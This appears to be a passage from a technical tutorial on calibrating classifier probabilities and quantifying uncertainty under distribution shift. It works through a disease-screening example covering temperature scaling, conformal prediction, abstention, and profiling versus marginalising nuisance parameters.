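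Suppose temperature scaling correctly lowers a raw confidence of 0.98 to 0.875 on the test data, where 87.5% of the network's answers at that raw confidence are correct. At the next hospital, the images are poorer and only 60% of such answers are correct. The scaled confidence is still 0.875, because the developer fitted T to the old data and it stays fixed. The right T for these cases would be 9.6, but nobody can know that without labels from the new hospital or an assumption that replaces them.

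### Correcting a probability for label shift

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction:

q(k | x) = p(k | x) rₖ / Σⱼ p(j | x) rⱼ, where rₖ = q(k)/p(k).

Suppose the screening classifier gives someone a 0.80 chance of disease, and this is calibrated for the test data, where 10% of people are sick. In deployment 1% are sick, so r is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for the sick class and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for the healthy class. The corrected probability is

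0.80 × 0.1 / (0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 1.1) = 0.08/0.30 = 0.27.

The label-shift correction divides everyone's odds by 11, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 11. Temperature scaling can't make this change, even with a temperature fitted on deployment data, because any positive temperature leaves probabilities above one half still above it.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated share of sick people. Across the inventory's range of 0.7% to 1.3%, the corrected probability runs from 0.20 to 0.32. The correction also affects the decision to scan, because the health authority considers a scan worthwhile at a 10% chance of disease, and the corrected probability reaches 10% only when the classifier's original probability reaches about 55%.

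Under covariate shift, by contrast, a probability of 0.80 that was right for a person's inputs is still right, and the correction would introduce a large error. It is therefore worth collecting the twenty labels on flagged people that the previous section used to tell the two kinds of shift apart before anyone changes the probabilities.

### Calibration studies under shift

The best-known early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). Its central result, as summarised in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), was that accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the data shifted. Ovadia and colleagues also found that traditional calibration after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

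In a 2025 study, Roschewitz and colleagues tested how far these findings hold under realistic changes, including new scanners, locations, patient populations and tissue stains. They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks, such as classifying wildlife photographs, chest X-rays, mammograms and tumour images. Some networks started from random weights, and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images.

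The classifiers built on foundation models were better calibrated under shift with every calibration method tested. A separate comparison of model sizes suggested that pretraining, rather than network size, explained this. These classifiers still needed calibration, because applying a good method after training significantly improved them further.

For single classifiers, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures to the labelled calibration data, even though the textures had nothing to do with tumours or wildlife. The researchers gave each texture an equal probability for every class, then fitted the temperature to the combined data. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well in most cases.

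Confident answers on the textures increase the loss, so the fitted temperature rises. Temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts. Once the researchers accounted for the unrelated images, they found no significant difference between the calibration methods.

On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on data like the original. Temperature scaling can have this effect because it uses the same T for every image. A T that reduces confidence enough for poor images may reduce it too much for good ones. A hospital that expects mostly familiar images might reasonably prefer the ordinary temperature.

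Ensembling three classifiers by averaging their probabilities improved calibration on both kinds of data. If two classifiers give a tumour a probability of 0.95 and the third gives 0.05, the average is 0.65. Averaging therefore lowers confidence when the classifiers disagree, but not when all three confidently make the same mistake.

Fitting a temperature to each classifier before averaging gave better calibration under shift, but fitting one to the average generally worked better on the original data. One likely reason is that averaging makes predictions underconfident on familiar images, and a temperature fitted afterwards raises confidence again. Adding the texture photographs often made ensembles worse, so the advice for single classifiers does not apply to them.

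The researchers also compared training methods. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower number, such as 0.975 in a two-class problem, and entropy regularisation rewards less concentrated probabilities. Combining them gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks when the classifiers were not calibrated afterwards. With calibration, no training method was consistently better than standard training.

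### When temperature scaling helps

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result with satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its output, and fitted a temperature on 400 clean images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

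Average accuracy was 84% on clean images and 34% at the third level of cloud. Temperature scaling did not lower the average ECE at that level. The ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders. A more elaborate classifier based on Gaussian processes, which represent uncertainty about the fitted function, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but raised it on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

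Calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to choosing an encoder for cloudy ones. The encoders' rankings on clean images and under the third level of cloud had a correlation of 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy, where 1 means the same order.

Temperature scaling did much better in some experiments in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, on shifted data for networks with standard training.

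| Dataset | What changes | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 41.9 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 25.8 | 36.2 |

The difference probably arises because temperature scaling removes overconfidence that was already present before the shift. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Office-Home, a collection of pictures in four styles, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 18.6 to 3.1 points on familiar styles and from 36.5 to 15.1 on an unfamiliar one. The classifiers in the satellite study had an ECE of only 3 to 4 points on clean images, so temperature scaling had little to correct. The hospital, camera and region results may also have an explanation less favourable to temperature scaling.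 WILDS supplies validation data from outside the training domains, and a temperature fitted to that data would already allow for some shift.

Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that needs no deployment data. It removes fine detail from some training images, so that the network relies more on shapes, and adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on ordinary images. ECE on CIFAR-10-C fell to 9.0 points. Checking only ECE would miss a loss of accuracy on Camelyon17, where one transformer network trained this way had an ECE of 10.1 instead of 16.3 but an accuracy of 76.0% instead of 82.4%.

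### Using unlabelled deployment data

Covariate shift can break calibration even though it leaves p(y | x) unchanged. Many different inputs can receive the same score, and the mix of those inputs may change. Suppose 80% of the people with a score of 0.80 have no other chronic illness, and 85% of them have the target disease. The other 20% have another chronic illness, and 60% of them have the target disease. Overall, 80% of the people with this score have the target disease, so the score is calibrated. At a clinic where half the people with this score have another chronic illness, 72.5% have the target disease.

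If two groups with the same score both had an 80% chance of disease, changing the mix of the groups would not change how often disease occurs at that score. More generally, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that under covariate shift, the frequency of each class at a given score stays the same if and only if the average true probability of that class among inputs with that score stays the same. The populations before and after the shift may otherwise be very different.

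They turn this condition into a training penalty. Training uses labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled cases from the new one. A second output of the network estimates the true probabilities p(y | x), and the penalty increases when cases with similar scores have different average estimates in the two settings.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on handwritten and printed digits. In the hardest test, networks trained on two other digit collections classified photographs of house numbers. The method reduced ECE for three networks from 62%, 68% and 81% to 22%, 37% and 38%, while temperature scaling left it at 61%, 68% and 77%. The method's improvements are large, but probabilities that are wrong by 22 points or more on average are still unsuitable for a medical decision. Calibration with labels from the new setting reduced the error to about 1%.

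The method also depends on the second output, which learns p(y | x) from the old labels. Those labels provide little information about an image unlike any in the old data, so the penalty may make the classifier consistent with a wrong estimate. The method would also be unsuitable for the screening classifier when the disease becomes rarer, because Dong and colleagues exclude label shift.

### When people disagree about the label

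Sometimes the labels are uncertain. If six of ten doctors would see a tumour in an image, a classifier that learns only the majority label may become confident about a case on which experts disagree. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, studied this with photographs that had about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs that had 100 each. For each pair, people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

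He fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the distribution of human answers, then measured how closely the resulting probabilities matched that distribution on held-out cases. The majority-label temperature gave a worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. The temperature fitted to human answers was always higher, at 1.3 to 3.5 times the majority-label temperature.

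Disagreement probably doesn't explain everything. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set and the other temperature on half of the test set, so only the second could adapt to the test questions. On one group of sentences, the second temperature reduced the smallest model's ECE from 0.241 to 0.041, which suggests that the majority-label temperature was a poor fit for reasons besides disagreement. The models were also only 50% to 53% accurate on that group, with three possible answers. Fitting both temperatures on the same cases would isolate the effect of the labels.

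For the screening classifier, the health authority could have several doctors each examine the same sample of people. If the doctors disagree about 10% of the sample, a predicted probability close to 0 or 1 for anyone in that 10% would indicate more certainty than the doctors have.

### Conformal prediction sets

A classifier can give a set of classes that is likely to contain the right one, instead of a probability. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier, and its guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities. The user chooses an error level α, such as 0.1 for sets that should contain the right class at least 90% of the time.

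1. Take n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. For each one, compute the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it the threshold t.
3. For a new case, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − t.

Suppose nine people have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.75, and α is 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, t is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, and the set includes every class with a predicted probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Someone with predicted probabilities of 0.70 for sick and 0.30 for healthy gets the set {sick}. Someone with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both classes.

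The guarantee holds because, if the new person comes from the same distribution as the other nine, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It is one of the eight lowest scores 80% of the time, and the set then contains the true class. With α = 0.05, the cutoff would be the tenth-lowest score, but there are only nine scores, so every set would have to include both classes. That error level requires at least 19 labelled cases.

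The argument fails under shift because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If the classifier makes more mistakes on the new hospital's images, more scores there exceed the old threshold. Suppose one patient in ten belongs to a new group for which the sets never contain the true label, while coverage for the others stays at 90%. Overall coverage falls to 81%, and the hospital would not notice the drop without labels.

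Label shift can raise overall coverage even when coverage within each class stays the same. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 60% of sick people and 93.3% of healthy people. If 10% of people are sick, overall coverage is 90%. If 1% are sick, it rises to 93%, although the sets still miss the true label for four in ten sick people. The remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class from its labelled cases and use it to decide whether that class belongs in the set. Coverage within each class is then at least 1 − α, even under label shift, because the distribution of inputs within each class doesn't change. For α = 0.1, this requires at least nine labelled sick people, and many more for a stable threshold.

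### Weights for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can restore the guarantee by giving each labelled case its importance weight, q(x)/p(x). The total weight also includes the new case's weight, because its score could be higher than all the others. The threshold becomes the lowest score for which the labelled cases at or below it have at least 1 − α of the total weight.

In the example, suppose the people with scores of 0.60 and 0.75 have another chronic illness. People with another illness made up 20% of the test population and make up 50% at the new clinic, so each has a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. Everyone else has a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. For a new person without another illness, the total weight is 7 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5 + 0.625 = 10, and the threshold must cover a weight of 8. The scores up to 0.60 have a combined weight of only 6.875, and those up to 0.75 have 9.375.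 The threshold rises to 0.75, and the prediction set for the person with chances of 0.70 and 0.30 now includes both classes.

For a new person who has another illness, the total weight is 11.875, and the threshold must cover 9.5 of it. The nine labelled people together cover only 9.375, so the set has to include both classes whatever the classifier predicts. This is sensible when only two of the labelled people have another illness, but many two-class sets would be of little use to the clinic.

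The coverage guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact. If the evaluator estimates the weights badly or p(y | x) has changed, coverage can again be too low. The guarantee also applies only to the average over patients, so coverage may be below 80% for one group and above 80% for another.

### Updating the error level online

If labels arrive soon after each prediction, the hospital can adjust the sets without knowing what kind of shift occurred. Let αₜ be the error level it uses for case t, and let mₜ be 1 if that set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. The update is

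αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where α is the target and γ controls the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss reduces the current level by 0.018, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.002. Nine successes balance one miss, so the level stays steady when the miss rate is 10%.

Adding up the updates over T cases shows that the average miss rate differs from α by |αₜ₊₁ − α₁|/(γT), with t = T. The level cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. At or below 0, the set includes every class, so the truth is always in it and the level rises. At or above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and the level falls. The difference between the average miss rate and the target is therefore at most

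(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a starting value of 0.1, this is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 5,000. The result requires no assumption about the shift, but it covers only the long-run average. A procedure that gave nine out of every ten people a set containing both classes and the tenth an empty set would achieve 90% coverage without providing any information about who is sick. An evaluator should therefore report how many sets contain one class, several or none, and report the miss rate for sick people separately.

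The guarantee also requires a label for every case. If the authority scans only flagged people, it never records the misses among people who weren't flagged, so the observed miss rate can stay at 10% while the real one is higher.

### Abstention

A classifier can also abstain and pass the case to a doctor. Usually it answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the answer rate and usually the error rate among the answers. A classifier that never answers makes no errors, so the error rate is uninformative without the answer rate, and the reverse is also true.

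To plot the trade-off, an evaluator sorts the N labelled cases from most to least confident. For each k from 1 to N, the horizontal position is the answer rate k/N, and the vertical position is the share of errors among the k most confident cases. The curve ends at the overall error rate when the answer rate is 100%. If confidence is useful, the curve is lower to the left.

The evaluator should draw one curve from the test data and another from labelled deployment cases, and mark the chosen confidence threshold on both. The same threshold may produce a different answer rate in deployment, so comparing the curves only at an answer rate of 80% could be misleading. The invented example below uses a threshold of 0.9.

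| | Answer rate | Error among answers | Error without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 80% | 5% | 12% |
| Deployment | 85% | 20% | 24% |

The classifier answers more often in deployment but makes four times as many errors per answer. A hospital that monitored only the answer rate might conclude that the new images were easier.

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve this curve, because it keeps the cases in the same order of confidence. It only changes which threshold gives which answer rate. If mistakes rank among the most confident cases, the hospital needs a better confidence signal or a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

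Lehmann and colleagues found that classifiers made many confident mistakes on their satellite images. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell towards zero as corruption became more severe. For a few encoders, abstaining slightly reduced accuracy under sensor noise. The researchers conclude that abstention based on confidence cannot avoid confident errors.

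Part of that decline is arithmetic. At 34% accuracy, removing a tenth of the cases can raise accuracy to at most 0.34/0.90 = 38%, even with a perfect ranking. At 15%, the limit is 17%. The area under the curve is more informative because it covers every answer rate. Lehmann and colleagues subtract the area for a perfect ranking to get the excess area. For a random ranking at accuracy a, the excess is −a ln a.

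| Condition | Average accuracy | Excess area | Excess area for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Cloud, third level | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 |
| Cloud, fifth level | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 |

The last column uses the average accuracy of the 16 encoders, so it is approximate. The excess area rose from about a quarter of the random figure to half and then to 70%. Confidence therefore still gave some information about which answers were right, even under heavy cloud, but a user could not rely on it to reach an acceptable error rate when two thirds or more of the answers were wrong.

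Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signals in the encoder's output, such as its distance from the training examples, instead of in the final confidence, but they did not test whether this improves abstention. An evaluator can compare such a signal with confidence on the same plot, but a reliable comparison requires many labels. If the classifier answers 80% of 200 labelled deployment cases, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If it answers only 20%, or 40 cases, the standard error is 3.4 points.

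## Including unknown conditions in the likelihood by profiling or marginalising

Labels from deployment rarely determine every error rate, so an evaluator usually has to report a result while some rates are still uncertain. The reported interval should be wider to reflect this uncertainty. To work out how much wider, the evaluator writes a single likelihood, which gives the probability of all the observations as a function of all the unknown quantities. It includes the uncertain conditions as nuisance parameters.

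### A likelihood for the screening result

Suppose the health authority screens 10,000 people in deployment and the classifier flags 585. Its true positive rate is 0.90. Earlier studies put its false positive rate f at 0.05, with a standard error of 0.005. If a share π of the population has the disease, the classifier flags a share q = 0.90π + (1 − π)f, so the likelihood is

L(π, f) = q⁵⁸⁵ (1 − q)⁹⁴¹⁵ × exp( −(f − 0.05)² / (2 × 0.005²) ),

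apart from constant factors. The first two factors describe the screening. The last, called a constraint term, stands for the earlier studies and becomes small when f is far from 0.05.

A constraint term is shorthand for the likelihood of a real measurement, and Cranmer recommends including that measurement in full if its data are available. If the 0.005 were only an expert's guess, there would be no such measurement, and strictly the authority should report a separate result for each value of f. Cranmer notes that this is cumbersome and that physicists often use a constraint term anyway.

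The likelihood is highest at f = 0.05 and π = 1.0%, the same estimate as the flagged-rate correction gave. Sampling error in the flagged share contributes 0.28 percentage points to the error in π, as before. A small increase in f lowers the estimate of π by (1 − π)/(0.90 − f) = 1.16 times as much, so an uncertainty of 0.5 points in f adds a systematic error of 0.58 points. The two errors are independent, so the total is √(0.28² + 0.58²) = 0.64 points.

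| Data | Sampling error | Error from f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people screened | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 people screened | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 screened, plus 2,000 known to be healthy | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 screened, plus 2,000 known to be healthy | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Screening a hundred times as many people removes nearly all the sampling error but reduces the total by only a tenth. The 2,000 healthy people help far more. They are a control sample, the counterpart of the physicists' control region. If the classifier flags 100 of them, the likelihood gains a factor f¹⁰⁰(1 − f)¹⁹⁰⁰. On its own, the control sample measures f with a standard error of 0.0049. Together with the earlier studies, the error is

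1/√(1/0.005² + 1/0.0049²) = 0.0035.

The authority would need about 6,500 healthy people to make the error from f as small as the sampling error.

This works because the same f appears in both parts of the likelihood, so the 2,000 people must come from the deployment population. If an evaluator has to use a different group but knows roughly how the two groups' false positive rates differ, they can multiply one rate by a conversion factor and treat that factor as another nuisance parameter.

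### The profile likelihood ratio

To find the interval for π, the evaluator compares how well each possible value fits the data. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, by Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), gives the formulas that most physicists at the Large Hadron Collider now use. They start from the profile likelihood ratio,

λ(π) = L(π, f̂(π)) / L(π̂, f̂).

The numerator uses f̂(π), the false positive rate that fits best when the share of positives is fixed at π. The denominator uses the best-fitting values of both parameters. The ratio is 1 at the best estimate and smaller elsewhere, so −2 ln λ(π) rises from zero as the fit gets worse.

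If π were 2% and f stayed at 5%, we would expect the classifier to flag 670 people instead of the 585 it did flag, and −2 ln λ would be 12.0. Profiling lets f fall to 4.3%, which lowers the expected number to 601 and −2 ln λ to 2.4. About 2.0 of that 2.4 comes from moving f by 1.4 standard errors, and the rest comes from the remaining difference between 601 and 585.

An approximation shows what profiling does to the error. Let d be the observed flagged share minus the share expected for a given π at f = 0.05, and let δ be the change in f. With bell curves for both measurements, the evaluator chooses δ to minimise

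(d − (1 − π)δ)²/σ_q² + δ²/σ_f²,

where σ_q is the sampling error of the flagged share and σ_f is the uncertainty of f. The minimum is

d² / (σ_q² + (1 − π)²σ_f²).

Profiling has added the two variances, exactly as in the calculation of the 0.64 points.

The interval follows from theorems by the statisticians Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald. In a large sample,

−2 ln λ(π) ≈ (π − π̂)²/σ²,

where σ is the total standard error of π̂. If π is the true share, (π − π̂)/σ follows a standard bell curve. Its square, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, exceeds 1.96² = 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore consists of every π for which −2 ln λ(π) is at most 3.84. The true value of f does not appear in this rule, so the evaluator can use the same limit whatever it is.

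For the screening data, the interval runs from zero to 2.25% without the control sample and from just above zero to 1.95% with it.

The rule needs a correction at zero because a share cannot be negative. If nobody has the disease, the unconstrained estimate will be negative about half the time, and the best permitted estimate is then zero. Cowan and colleagues show that −2 ln λ(0) is zero in those cases and follows the chi-square distribution in the others, so a test of π = 0 at the 5% level uses a threshold of 2.71. For the screening data, −2 ln λ(0) is 2.4 without the control sample and 4.0 with it, so the authority needs those 2,000 healthy people to rule out that every flag was a false alarm.

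### Planning with the Asimov dataset

To estimate a study's precision before collecting data, Cowan and colleagues recommend analysing an artificial dataset in which every count equals its expected value. They call it the Asimov dataset, after an Isaac Asimov story in which one representative voter replaces the whole electorate. The counts need not be whole numbers, because the factorials cancel in the likelihood ratio.

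The screening example is already an Asimov dataset, since 585 and 100 are exactly the numbers expected for π = 1% and f = 5%. The standard error follows from any other value of π:

σ ≈ |π − 1%| / √(−2 ln λ(π)).

At π = 2%, this gives 1/√2.44 = 0.64 points without the control sample and 1/√4.27 = 0.48 points with it. The 0.48 differs slightly from the 0.49 in the table because the true curve is not quite a parabola.

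The authority can use the method to compare plans. Screening another 10,000 people would reduce the total error from 0.64 to 0.61 points, while confirming that 2,000 people are healthy would reduce it to 0.49. These are typical values, and results from real data will fluctuate around them.

### Where the large-sample formulas fail

The theorems of Wilks and Wald hold for large samples, but a nuisance parameter may be estimated from a small one. Suppose the authority has only 40 healthy people with which to estimate a false positive rate f whose true value is 5%. There is a 13% chance that the classifier flags none of them. The best estimate of f is then zero, and −2 ln λ at 5% is 4.1, so the 95% interval excludes the true rate. The interval also excludes it when the classifier flags six or more people. Overall, the interval contains the true rate 86% of the time instead of 95%.

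Cowan and colleagues tested the approximation in a counting experiment with an unknown background and an equally large control sample. For results where the formula gave a significance of four standard deviations, they calculated the true significance by simulation. The formula understated the significance when very few background events were expected, but was within 10% of the true value once the expected background exceeded about four events. Above about five, it slightly overstated the significance, then quickly became more accurate as the expected background grew.

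Burns and Fisher (2011), in *Testing the approximations described in "Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics"*, compared the signal strength needed for a given confidence level under the asymptotic formulas and under a fuller calculation. When the background's size was uncertain by up to 50%, the two results agreed to within about 5%. When the uncertainty differed above and below the nominal value, the formulas gave unusable results once the larger side reached 35%. Burns and Fisher took the fuller calculation as the truth, so their study measures how well the two methods agree and does not measure coverage directly.

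### Averaging over the unknown conditions

Marginalising replaces the maximum over f with an average:

L_m(π) = ∫ L(π, f) η(f) df,

where η(f) is the weight given to each false positive rate before any measurement. If η is uniform and both measurements follow bell curves, the integral is proportional to

(σ_q² + (1 − π)²σ_f²)^(−1/2) × exp( −d² / (2(σ_q² + (1 − π)²σ_f²)) ).

Marginalising gives the same exponent as profiling. It adds only a factor in front, which changes by less than 2% between π = 0 and π = 2%, so both methods give 1.0% with an error of 0.64 points. In an exactly linear model with constant errors, this factor would be constant and the two curves would have the same shape. *Summary of the recent PHYSTAT-ν Workshops* (2017), a report on statistics in neutrino physics, gives the same result for any number of parameters if the likelihood is Gaussian and the weights are uniform.

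Physicists have also used a hybrid method that averages over the nuisance parameters but treats the parameter of interest in the ordinary frequentist way. To test whether π could be 2%, the evaluator would take the following steps.

1. Draw many values of f from a bell curve with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.005.
2. For each value, calculate the probability that the classifier flags 585 people or fewer when π is 2%.
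3. Average these probabilities.

With f fixed at 5%, the probability is about 0.03%, so the evaluator would reject a share of 2%. The average probability is about 6%, so the evaluator would not reject that share at the 5% level.

The best-known version comes from a 1992 paper by Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland, who wanted an upper limit on the rate of a process when the exposure, which converts a count into a rate, was uncertain. Because counts are whole numbers, adding an uncertainty could make the usual limits tighter instead of looser, and they wanted to reduce this effect. Cousins recalls in *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (Cousins and Wasserman, 2024) that he and Highland did not realise in their first draft that they had put a Bayesian average inside a frequentist limit, and that a colleague explained it to them before publication. Cranmer objects that the hybrid mixes two meanings of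 probability and does not guarantee coverage. Cousins replies that frequentist checks of its coverage can justify it.

### When the two methods disagree

Profiling and marginalising can give very different answers when a nuisance parameter has a wide range and a nonlinear effect. Suppose the false positive rate is exactly 5% and the sample is so large that the flagged share is known to be 5.85%. People now come for screening much earlier in the disease, and the true positive rate could be anything from 0.10 to 0.90. The data then require

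π × (TPR − 0.05) = 0.0085,

so π is 1% if the true positive rate is 0.90 and 17% if it is 0.10.

Every share of sick people between 1% and 17% fits perfectly for some true positive rate, so the profile likelihood is flat over that range. If the evaluator gives every true positive rate the same weight, the marginal likelihood is instead proportional to 1/π, so a share of 17% has one seventeenth the likelihood of a share of 1%. This is because when few people are sick, changing the true positive rate has little effect on the flagged share, so a wide range of rates fits almost equally well and contributes to the average.

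This preference for small shares depends on the choice of weights. An evaluator who gave equal weight to every value of 1/(TPR − 0.05) would get a marginal likelihood proportional to π, which favours 17% over 1% by the same factor. Neither choice is obviously more neutral. The profile likelihood does not depend on how the evaluator expresses the parameter.

Profiling can give biased estimates when there are many nuisance parameters and few data for each. Suppose 100 laboratories each measure a different blood sample twice, and an evaluator wants the variance σ² of a single measurement. The true value for each sample is a nuisance parameter. Profiling sets it to the midpoint of the two readings, and the readings lie closer to their midpoint, on average, than to the true value. The variance estimate therefore averages σ²/2, and adding more laboratories does not correct it. Averaging over the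 true values with uniform weights removes this bias. Cousins and Wasserman warn that neither method may be useful when the number of nuisance parameters is very large.

*PhyStat-ν 2016 at the IPMU* (2018), a record of a discussion between physicists and statisticians, notes that profile likelihoods "are not true likelihoods", which occasionally causes problems. It treats marginalising as unproblematic for a detector parameter that nobody wants to report, but more delicate for a parameter that readers may care about. In the screening study, the reagent's effect is like the detector parameter, so averaging over it is unproblematic. But if the authority reports precision and averages over the share of people with the disease, it should explain the weights it gives to different values of that share as fully as it explains the result.

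Particle physicists tend to profile, in large part because it is convenient. Cousins lists the field's long frequentist tradition, software that profiles by default, and formulas that exist for profiling but not for marginalising. Finding a maximum also tends to need less computing than integrating over many parameters.

### A comparison of coverage

Cousins and Wasserman compare the methods on small counts, where they differ most. The original example is a telescope pointed at a possible source and then away from it, but a small clinic fits equally well. The clinic's classifier flags 10 of its patients and 2 people in an equally large group known to be healthy. The evaluator wants to know how strongly these counts suggest that any of the patients are sick. The table gives the strength of the evidence in standard deviations, where 2 corresponds to a one-sided probability of 2.3% and 3 to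 0.13%.

| | 10 patients, 2 controls flagged; equal groups | 10 patients, 2 controls flagged; twice as many controls | 6 patients, 0 controls flagged; twice as many controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalising, uniform weights | 2.07 | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| Exact binomial test | 2.07 | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| Adjusted binomial test (mid-P) | 2.28 | 3.44 | 3.20 |
| Profiling, with pseudo-experiments | 2.32 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
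| Profiling, with the large-sample formula | 2.41 | 3.58 | 3.63 |

The exact test uses only the 12 flagged people. If nobody is sick, each flagged person is equally likely to come from either group, and the probability that 10 or more are patients is 79/4,096, or 1.9%. Marginalising with uniform weights gives the same answer. The physicist Jim Linnemann first noticed this agreement in numerical results and then proved it. Profiling gives a significance of √(2(10 ln(10/6) + 2 ln(2/6))) = 2.41 standard deviations, where 6 is the best-fitting common value for the two groups.

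The exact test is too cautious, which can make profiling seem to overstate the evidence. Counts are whole numbers, so a test that never exceeds its stated error rate usually stays well below it. Cousins used pseudo-experiments to calculate the real error rate of profiling in two cases with equal groups. Claims of 3 standard deviations had an actual significance of 3.0 when the expected background was 10, and claims of 5 had an actual significance of 5.0 when it was 20. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two cases.

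Rolke, López and Conrad (2005), in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, tested profiling much more widely. They combined a Poisson signal with an uncertain background and an uncertain efficiency, which correspond to the false and true positive rates, and found good coverage throughout, even when parameters were at the edge of their range. Results for marginalising are mixed. Conrad and Tegenfeldt studied the coverage and power of marginalised intervals in *Likelihood ratio intervals with Bayesian treatment of uncertainties*, and Cousins counts their cases as favourable. He also cites a 2005 result by Cranmer in which marginalising a background with a Gaussian uncertainty badly overstated a signal's significance.

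For the screening classifier, profiling is the better default because the counts are large and profiling requires no choice of weights. Computing both answers takes little work, and Cousins recommends reporting both. If they disagree, the weights or the small-sample behaviour matter, and the evaluator should check the coverage on simulated data before trusting either interval.

### Templates for binned scores

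A single threshold discards most of the information in the scores. The evaluator can instead divide the scores into bins and fit the number of people in each. This requires a template for each class. If s_b and h_b are the shares of sick and healthy people whose scores fall in bin b, the expected number in that bin is

ν_b = 10,000 × (π s_b(α) + (1 − π) h_b(α)),

where α is a nuisance parameter, such as the shift caused by a new reagent. The likelihood is a product of Poisson probabilities, one per bin, and a constraint term exp(−α²/2). By convention, α = 0 is the nominal condition and α = ±1 are shifts of one standard deviation.

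The inventory lists the reagent's effect as ±0.1 standard deviations of the healthy scores. A score of 0 is the healthy average, and the classifier flags scores above 1.64. The templates below are for 100 sick and 9,900 healthy people, with the bell-shaped scores assumed earlier.

| Score | Sick: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | Healthy: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.64 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 9,499 | 9,405 | 9,294 |
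| 1.64 to 3 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 391 | 482 | 587 |
| Above 3 | 43 | 47 | 51 | 10 | 13 | 18 |

A fit needs values between these columns, so the evaluator interpolates. For α = 0.5, a straight line gives 534 healthy people in the middle bin, while the correct number under the bell curve is 532. Cranmer notes that straight lines have a kink at α = 0 when the upward and downward changes differ, which can interfere with a numerical search for the maximum, and that they can predict negative counts for large shifts. An exponential rule, which multiplies the nominal count by (587/482)^α for positive α, keeps counts positive and gives 532 here, but it also has a kink. A third rule joins a smooth polynomial between −1 and +1 to exponentials outside that range.

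With one simulation for the nominal condition and two for each nuisance parameter, 50 parameters need 101 simulations. Varying one condition at a time keeps the number this low, but Cranmer warns that the combined effect of several changes may not be the sum or product of their separate effects.

In this example, a reagent uncertainty of ±0.1 moves the false positive rate by about one point in either direction, so a fit to the flagged total alone would have an error of 1.26 points on π. Fitting three bins instead reduces the error to 0.18 points. People in the middle bin are nearly all healthy, so the fit can use their number to estimate how far the reagent has shifted the scores. Given that shift, the number of people in the top bin, most of whom are sick, determines π.

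But the improvement depends on knowing the templates. If the healthy template were estimated from 2,000 people, only about three of them would score above 3, so the estimate of 13 healthy people in the top bin would be uncertain by about 8. One percentage point of disease adds 47 people to that bin, so this uncertainty alone produces an error of about 0.17 percentage points in π, nearly as much as the whole error of the fit. Each poorly measured bin therefore needs its own nuisance parameter.

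### Pulls, impacts and tight constraints

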